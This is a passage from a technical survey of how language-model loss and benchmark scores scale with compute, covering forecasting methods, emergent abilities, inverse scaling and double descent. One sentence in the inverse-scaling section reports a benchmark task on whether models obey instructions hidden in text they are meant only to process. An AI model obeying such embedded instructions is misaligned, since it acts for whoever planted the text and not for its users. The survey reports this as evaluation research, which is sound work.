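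Suppose the size term follows Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 up to a trillion parameters and an exponent of 0.10 beyond that, with a fairly sharp break (f = 0.25). Up to 16 billion parameters, the broken and unbroken curves differ by less than one part in a hundred million, which no experiment could detect. At 100 trillion parameters, the size term is three times as large on the broken curve as on the unbroken one. The exponent could equally well rise at the break, and experiments on small models could not detect that either.

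Caballero and colleagues trained a small network to add four-digit numbers. Its error starts to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They averaged over 1,000 runs at each training-set size, but could forecast the rest of the curve only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed data reaching as far as the break, so measuring the earlier part more carefully would not have helped.

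The Chinchilla data show some signs of a gentler bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results, the lines gave different forecasts. They noted this curvature but left it out of their formula. Their three methods also diverge outside the tested range. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the recommended number of training tokens is 20, 20 or 27 billion, depending on the method. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, it is 216, 292 or 1,426 trillion, though the early stop in the search accounts for much of the last figure.

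A theory of why loss follows a power law could help researchers predict where the law will stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust their laws. Mathematicians have since derived power laws for simplified models of learning, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining its causes. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises reporting a single best curve, since even flexible formulas such as the broken law leave the forecast uncertain.

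### How well forecasts of loss have done

The best check on a formula is to fit it to the smaller runs and measure how well it predicts the largest ones. Caballero and colleagues report such tests for five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, each trained on increasing amounts of text. A pure power law, with no constant for irreducible loss, typically missed the losses of the largest runs by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding the constant cut the error to 0.03% to 0.17%. A broken power law, which lets the curve bend, did slightly better on four of the five models and slightly worse on the other, so the bend made little difference in this range. Errors were larger for machine translation, where the power law with a constant missed by 1% to 6%.

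*Skaling* (2026) tests forecasts for larger models as well as larger training sets. It compares the Chinchilla formula, which adds the effects of size and data, with one in which those effects interact. On one large collection of runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, but their forecasts differed in accuracy. The Chinchilla formula's error was about twice as large for models beyond the fitted range as within it, and three times as large far outside the range. Compared with the Chinchilla formula, the alternative had about half the error within the range and a third of the error for larger models, but it was hardly better far outside the range.

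Changing the training data can also make a forecast less accurate, and some changes matter more than others. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code, and found exponents for the best model size of 0.50 and 0.53, close to their main result. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better training text shifted the best balance towards larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. A forecast made with one mixture of text may therefore need refitting for another.

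To forecast a large model's loss, developers first train a series of small models with the recipe they plan to use for the large one, as OpenAI did before training GPT-4. The forecast is usually close, often within a fraction of a percent, if the recipe stays the same and the large model is not far outside the range they have tested.

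## Forecasting test scores from smaller models

A developer who can forecast a large model's loss must still predict its test score. Extrapolating from the scores of smaller models often fails. On a hard test, the small models may all score near zero, or near the guessing rate if the test is multiple-choice. Many forecasters therefore work in two steps.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

First, forecasters give each small model the test questions and record its loss on the correct answers. This loss tends to fall steadily with compute, even while the models get most questions wrong, so forecasters can extend the trend to the large model. They then convert the forecast loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the guessing rate, rises steeply and levels off near the top.

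In the following invented example, each question has four options. Every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss on the correct answer by 0.1, and accuracy follows the curve 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(10 × (0.9 − loss)), where σ is the standard sigmoid.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss on the correct answer | Accuracy | Accuracy if the loss were 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 25.5% | 25.3% |
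| 10²² | 1.20 | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.90 | 62.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy rises by only three points between the first two models, which could easily be noise, while the loss falls by a clear 0.2. But the large model lies on the steep part of the curve, so an error of 0.05 in the loss shifts its forecast by nine points, while the same error hardly matters for the small models. If all the models used to fit the curve lie on its flat part, nobody can tell where the steep part begins.

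*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) applies this method to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The test was ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions at school level. The small runs used up to 10²² operations, and the large one used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but gives no figure for the error. Meta fitted the trend in loss to the small runs alone, but fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models as well, some of which had used more compute than any of the small runs. The step from loss to accuracy therefore extrapolated less far than the factor of 3,800 suggests.

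A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had presented two forecasts. In one, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and describes it as highly accurate.

The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its results on each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reports that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI again gave no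 error figures.

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was narrower than a forecast of the usual score, because OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate. Suppose one model passes two problems 10% and 90% of the time, and another passes each 30% of the time. Their average logarithms are equal, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.3 × 0.3, but their average scores are 50% and 30%. Zero also has no finite logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. This excluded problems that small models never solve, for which a forecast would be most informative.

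### Average scores and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, carried out a larger test and published all the results. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Instead of the loss on correct answers, they used the loss on general text, and related it to the share of wrong answers by the formula

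error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the data. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error shrinks. Gadre and colleagues forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs that together took a twentieth of that model's compute. Forecasting its loss took about a three-hundredth of its compute.

They had picked the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by ten points or more. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 separately. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

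Both papers can be right, even about the same models. Gadre and colleagues warned that single tasks can be hard to predict. They excluded tasks on which small models show no sign of ability, and averaging the rest cancelled much of the remaining irregularity. If each task's score typically differs from its trend by four points, and these deviations are independent, the average of 17 tasks typically differs from its trend by 4/√17, or about one point.

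Lourie, Hu and Cho arrived at the figure of 39% by sorting curves by shape. They did not test forecasts, though *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as evidence that few such laws extrapolate reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden S-shaped rises as irregular, although the two-step method could fit some of these once the rise had begun.

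Their other results are more worrying for forecasters, because small changes in method altered the curves. One comparison used models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, both groups lay on one curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code instead, with the models and their answers unchanged, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, this switch reversed which training text looked better.

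Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that two research teams both used, and found that three scaled differently in the two teams' results. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in the other team's. The teams used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's results showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments and could disappear with better ones.

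The 2022 forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tests whether tasks that improve quickly from one model size to the next also improve quickly at the following step. For Google's PaLM models, a task's gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 billion to 540 billion. Data from Gopher and Chinchilla gave similar results.

Several commenters blamed noise, since many of the tasks had only about a hundred questions. The post's author replied that noise alone would make the correlation negative, because an error in the middle model's score raises one gain and lowers the other. If a task's true scores are 40, 50 and 60, and the middle model happens to score 45, the gains are 5 and 15 instead of 10 and 10. If the gains differed only because of noise, and the noise was equally large in all three scores, the correlation would be −0.5.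 Another commenter fairly replied that if the correlation is near zero, some tasks must really improve faster than others, by just enough to offset the noise. Fitting a curve to many models would reduce the problem, because one lucky or unlucky score affects a curve less than it affects a comparison of two gains.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have a further source of irregularity, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

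1. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write.
2. Taking the exponential turns this back into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share among them.
4. The model scores 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The first two steps involve only the correct option, but the third and fourth also depend on the wrong ones. Suppose a question asks why summers are warmer than winters. The table gives invented probabilities for two models:

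| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's axis is tilted (correct) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The Earth is closer to the Sun | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The Sun has more sunspots | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ocean currents speed up | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.204 | 0.916 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has learned that one of the four options should come next, and it gives the correct one more probability than the smaller model did. But it has also learned a common mistake, and the matching wrong option gains even more probability. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the score drops from 1 to 0. If this happened on 10 of 100 questions and the model's choices on the other 90 stayed the same, accuracy would fall by ten points, even if the correct answer gained probability on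 every question.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between score and compute. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the two across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Taking the exponential did not change this proportion, because they compared only the order of the scores. The proportion was about 40% after the third step, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further.

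A smoother scoring rule does not solve the problem. The Brier score, for instance, adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better, and in the example the score worsens from 0.33 to 0.57 because it also depends on the shares of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts among wrong answers do not cancel out over a whole test. That seems right, since a wrong answer that overtakes the correct one loses the model a point, and nothing guarantees an opposite change on another question. But the number of such losses could still change smoothly with compute, and that is enough for a forecaster who fits an S-curve to the whole test. This may be why Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge came close even though scores on its individual questions are irregular. To forecast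 individual questions, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest modelling the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that this probability usually rises with that of the correct option, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, and they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate it accurately.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Each step of a two-step forecast adds its own error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute directly:

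−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. This formula also gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if each multiplication of compute by some fixed factor halves the right-hand side, accuracy might rise from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%.

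Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Forecasts from a broken power law, which has more constants to fit, were off by 2.5 points on average.

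They report that their method also extrapolated better than the two-step one, and it can handle a wider range of tests. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) applies the two-step method to tests in which a model ranks fixed options. When a model has to write a program instead, it is unclear which loss the two-step method should use, because many different programs are correct.

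However, the direct method has had an easier task than Meta's forecast. It extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, compared with 3,800 for Meta, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points better than guessing. The method can predict further improvement once scores have started to rise, but its published results have not shown that it can predict when the rise will start.

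### When small models score near zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a signal from weak models by making the test easier in controlled steps. They give a model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words hidden. They then fit one S-shaped formula to compute and the amount of help together, and use it to calculate a larger model's accuracy with no help at all. In one family of models, scores on GSM8K without help stayed near zero up to 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%.

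Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the hints reduced the median error for the largest model from 21 percentage points with a standard curve to 4.3. In the longest-range test, van Adrichem and colleagues used models with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 10²³, a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low.

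The headline comparison includes only cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, which is where a standard curve performs worst. Hints also require a known solution, so forecasters can use them for school mathematics but not for a problem that nobody has solved. For the thousandfold forecast, a stronger model that had been given the solution helped choose each word of the answer.

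Patel and colleagues also use worked solutions, but their models do not have to produce answers. They run an expert's solution through a model and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among its five most likely guesses. A model that cannot find the solution itself may still predict the next step from the previous ones. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare tokens more weight. Using measurements from early in training, they forecast accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute alone.

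They also used their measures to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests in mathematics, science and programming. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Rankings by loss on ordinary web text reached only 0.36. General loss is a poor guide to which model reasons better when models differ in training data and post-training as well as size, as these did.

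### Forecasting from other models' records

Forecasters can also use models that other people have trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fits an underlying scale of ability to the benchmark scores of public models. This saves the cost of training a new series of models, but Patel and colleagues point out that such methods need many models that already score above a trivial level.

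Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast test scores, using 144 past training runs as examples. Each run included repeated scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the new model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. It then forecasts the scores for the rest of the run, up to five times the compute already used.

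The network's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Forecasts from S-shaped curves based on loss were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. But the network forecasts the later part of a training run from the beginning of the same run, so a developer has to start training the large model before using the network.

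In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate what benchmark scores a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models, most of them adapted by different people from the same base models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives a score of 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

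To test the boundaries, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point miss can still mean that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended, 4% instead of 2%. Over all six benchmarks, the average miss was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, as newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so their forecasts cover later models but not larger training runs.

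### How small the experiments can be

Many more researchers could afford to make forecasts if they could start from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small models can be and still follow the regular pattern in loss. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with 268 million. These had eight times as many parameters as the largest models used in the fit and took about 64 times as much compute.

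The result depended mainly on how carefully they chose the training settings. When they tried 4 randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they found no scaling law. The law was still unreliable with 16 combinations, visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Making smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of training also cut the squared error of the forecast at 268 million parameters by 98%.

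A long extrapolation can be unreliable even after careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which dominates at large scale. This uncertainty can affect design choices. They compared two places to put normalisation layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal numbers in a reasonable range. One design had lower loss at the sizes they tested. The extended curves crossed when each design had its own irreducible loss, giving the other design lower loss at larger sizes, but did not cross when both designs shared the same value.

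These forecasts were of loss, so using them to judge capability requires a further assumption. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities if their losses are equal. They checked this on several tasks easy enough for small models, and both designs followed the same relation between loss and accuracy. They accept that the relation breaks down when the training data changes. A developer who wants to know whether new data will make a large model better at a particular task therefore can't rely on loss, and gets much less help from small experiments.

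## Abilities that appear suddenly or get worse with size

Forecasts of test scores work best once the scores have started to rise. On some tasks, increasingly large models do no better than chance until one suddenly succeeds. On others, larger models do worse than smaller ones. Both patterns cast doubt on the idea that capability grows predictably with size.

### What counts as an emergent ability

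*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until they reach 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, where the score rises sharply. For Google's LaMDA models, the sharp rise comes only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

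Models needed even more scale to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance with much the same design, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

People who call an ability emergent may mean that the score jumps, that the underlying skill jumps, or that nobody could have forecast the jump. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a student who improves by two marks a year goes from failing to passing in a single year, although the skill grew steadily and a teacher could have predicted the year. The graphs by Wei and colleagues show only that scores jump. They infer that nobody could predict the jump by extrapolating the same score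 from smaller models. This is true if those scores are all near zero, but a forecaster might use other measurements.

The jumps also look more abrupt than they are because the graphs have logarithmic axes. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic came between two adjacent model sizes, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the model had nearly doubled in size.

The number of parameters at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. They suggest that PaLM's better training data and different design may explain this.

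### The argument that the scoring rule creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. (Schaeffer also led the later study of how wrong options affect multiple-choice scores.) Their argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, the loss on each token falls smoothly.
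2. The probability p of getting each token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is correct with probability p^L.
4. For long answers, p^L stays near zero while p is low or middling, then climbs steeply as p approaches 1.

For a ten-digit answer with one token per digit, this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
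|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 corrects three digits per answer on average but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.98 corrects fewer than two digits and adds 71 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model at 0.50 gets only about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

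Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent, but the formula matched their results for GPT-3 models. They collected the models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted only fully correct answers, the scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some whole answers right, more often than they would by chance.

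Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which require either an exact match with the right answer or the highest probability on the right option. That percentage would be less striking if most tasks used those two rules anyway. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored its answers with the smoother Brier score.

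Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

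### Where the argument falls short

Sometimes only complete success matters. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. If a model goes from rarely completing a dangerous task to usually completing it, the change is real for anyone affected, even if each step improved gradually. The metric argument therefore casts doubt only on the claim that the skill jumped, not on the jump in the score.

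It also makes the jump easier to forecast, because a forecaster who knows how p will grow can calculate when p^L will rise sharply. But small errors in p become larger errors in p^L. For example, predicting a p of 0.90 when the true value is 0.93 gives a forecast of 35% for the ten-digit task instead of 48%.

Some smoother measures still show an abrupt change in trend. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and two Chinese-language tests), all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, after which scores gradually climbed.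 The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. These never got clearly above chance on the same four tests, so a forecaster with only their results would have seen no trend.

For MMLU and the similar Chinese test C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. The bend remained at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before that point, but they explain that this need not reflect any skill. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if each of the four options is correct equally often. A model that always gives each option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, without having learned anything about the questions. Smooth scoring rules can therefore create the appearance of progress, in addition to the apparent jumps that all-or-nothing rules can create.

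These results support a threshold more than a sudden jump, because scores on the four tests were flat and then rose gradually. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on GSM8K, where a model has to get a whole calculation right and the metric argument applies most naturally. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their tokeniser and their mixture of English and Chinese text.

Measuring progress by loss explains why the number of parameters needed for an ability keeps changing. In these experiments, models of different sizes had similar scores when their losses were equal, so a small model with enough training can pass the same threshold as a large one. Among the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models that Wei and colleagues examined, only those with at least 70 billion parameters clearly beat chance on MMLU. Du and colleagues note that a newer model, Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters,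 scored higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion and took less compute to train.

### Identical models that learn different things

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size. But training starts from random parameters and usually presents the text in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed.

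In one experiment, 200 models of each size were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers fairly well while the rest mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models and their average score both rose gradually with size. But a graph with only one model per size could show either a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the models' random seeds.

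Suppose that 10% of small models, 40% of medium ones and 80% of large ones learn a skill, and that models that learn it score 90 while the rest score 0. The average score rises with size from 9 to 36 to 72. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 43% chance of getting scores of 0, 0 and 90, which looks like an emergent ability. There is also a 14% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

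This finding complicates the metric argument because the two groups remained separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. In these experiments, a single model either had the skill or lacked it, while the probability of acquiring it changed smoothly. No one-layer model learned to add longer numbers, whatever its width, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Most three-layer models still failed, so the minimum size for learning a skill can be well below the size at which a typical model learns it.

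Training real language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random numbers, and trained it again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. For a model three times larger, 10% was enough to reach that level.

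The models also split into groups by their loss on the MMLU questions, but not by their ordinary training loss. An accurate forecast of general loss may therefore not reveal that two training runs will differ on a particular task. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned the answer format, not in whether they knew law or chemistry. It is unclear how often the largest models vary in this way, since nobody trains them dozens of times with different seeds.

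### Seeing an ability coming

If a skill is just out of a model's reach, a little help may reveal it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave that help through extra training on examples of the task. Models that had been at chance began to succeed, and the more examples they received, the weaker a model could be and still succeed. Snell and colleagues described a model's score by the formula

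score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. The researchers measured how E changes with the number of training examples, then extended that trend down to the few examples in an ordinary test prompt. This let them forecast when models that have not yet been trained will begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues' forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value on MMLU, GSM8K and two language tests, and often much closer. In the best cases, they could forecast the start of the rise using models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. But an error of 0.1 corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in compute, or more, for models of the size they used, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. They also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA scores still rose suddenly when they measured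 the probability of the correct answer.

The hints of van Adrichem and colleagues have reached much further, up to a thousand times the compute. Their method works because hints and compute are partly interchangeable. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀ compute + β₂ × hint + β₃)

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier and the three βs are constants. If tenfold compute adds 1 to the sum in brackets and revealing another tenth of the solution adds 0.5, then two tenths of the solution are worth a tenfold increase in compute. Small models with large hints can then stand in for large models without hints.

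When a stronger model helped to choose each word, as in the thousandfold forecast, the largest error was 6.6 points. That error came from a forecast based on models with 0.03% of the target's compute. Revealing parts of the solution worked less well for forecasting models with much more compute. One version gave forecasts that were much too low beyond about ten times the compute, and another gave forecasts that were much too high. Random variation also affected the forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained only one model at most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

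The smooth response to hints suggests that models make progress on GSM8K while their ordinary scores are still near zero. Neither method forecast an ability that no existing model had, because the researchers chose benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded so that they could check the forecasts. The methods also can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Scores that fall as models grow

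*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted a set of questions, an argument for why the task mattered and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The top prize was $100,000. Eleven tasks won prizes.

In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, takes the bet and happens to win. It was still a bad decision, because the average result is a loss of $89.50. But in the examples that precede the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. A model can answer all of these examples correctly using only the outcome, and larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading shortcut.

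*Inverse Scaling* also reports a task on which scores rose and then fell as models got larger. The task tests whether a model obeys an instruction hidden in text that it should only process. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have predicted further improvement.

Many of the downward trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that scores on six of the eleven tasks turned upward again. With a single worked example in the prompt, every task showed either this U-shape or a flat line. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes the same reversal on Hindsight Neglect. One plausible explanation is that small models detect no pattern, medium-sized ones find the shortcut, and the largest can calculate the odds. Extending the falling curves would therefore have given wrong predictions for several of the contest's best-known results.

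Some scores still fall as models get larger. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark questions on which larger models do worse, in four families including Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The share of such questions ranged from 3.9% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ. On these questions, smaller Llama models scored 48% to 68% and larger ones 41% to 54%. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because some questions will favour smaller models by chance, and selecting the questions with the largest reversals makes the gap look bigger. Limiting the length of answers reversed the order, which suggests the larger models had the necessary ability but lost points through long-winded answers.

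### Double descent

Prediction error can also rise with model size. In double descent, a network's error on new examples falls as the number of parameters grows, then rises, then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows this effect in image-recognition networks trained for up to 4,000 passes through a set of pictures, 15% of which were deliberately mislabeled.

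*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that the peak occurs where a model has barely enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly. Such a model has almost no freedom in how it fits them, so it needs extreme parameter values to reproduce random errors in the data. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one with less extreme values.

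Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, gives a simple case. Suppose that the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution and that the outputs are pure noise, so the best prediction is always zero. With n examples and d weights, the average extra error is d/(n − d − 1) times the variance of the noise if d is less than n − 1. If d is more than n + 1, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the set with the smallest total square gives an extra error of n/(d − n − 1). For 100 examples:

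| Weights | Extra error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

If there were a real pattern to learn, the error would usually also fall before this peak, which gives the two descents. The same formulas show that extra data can increase the error. A model with 100 weights has an extra error of 1.0 with 50 examples but 10.0 with 90, because the additional examples bring it closer to the point where it can only just fit them all.

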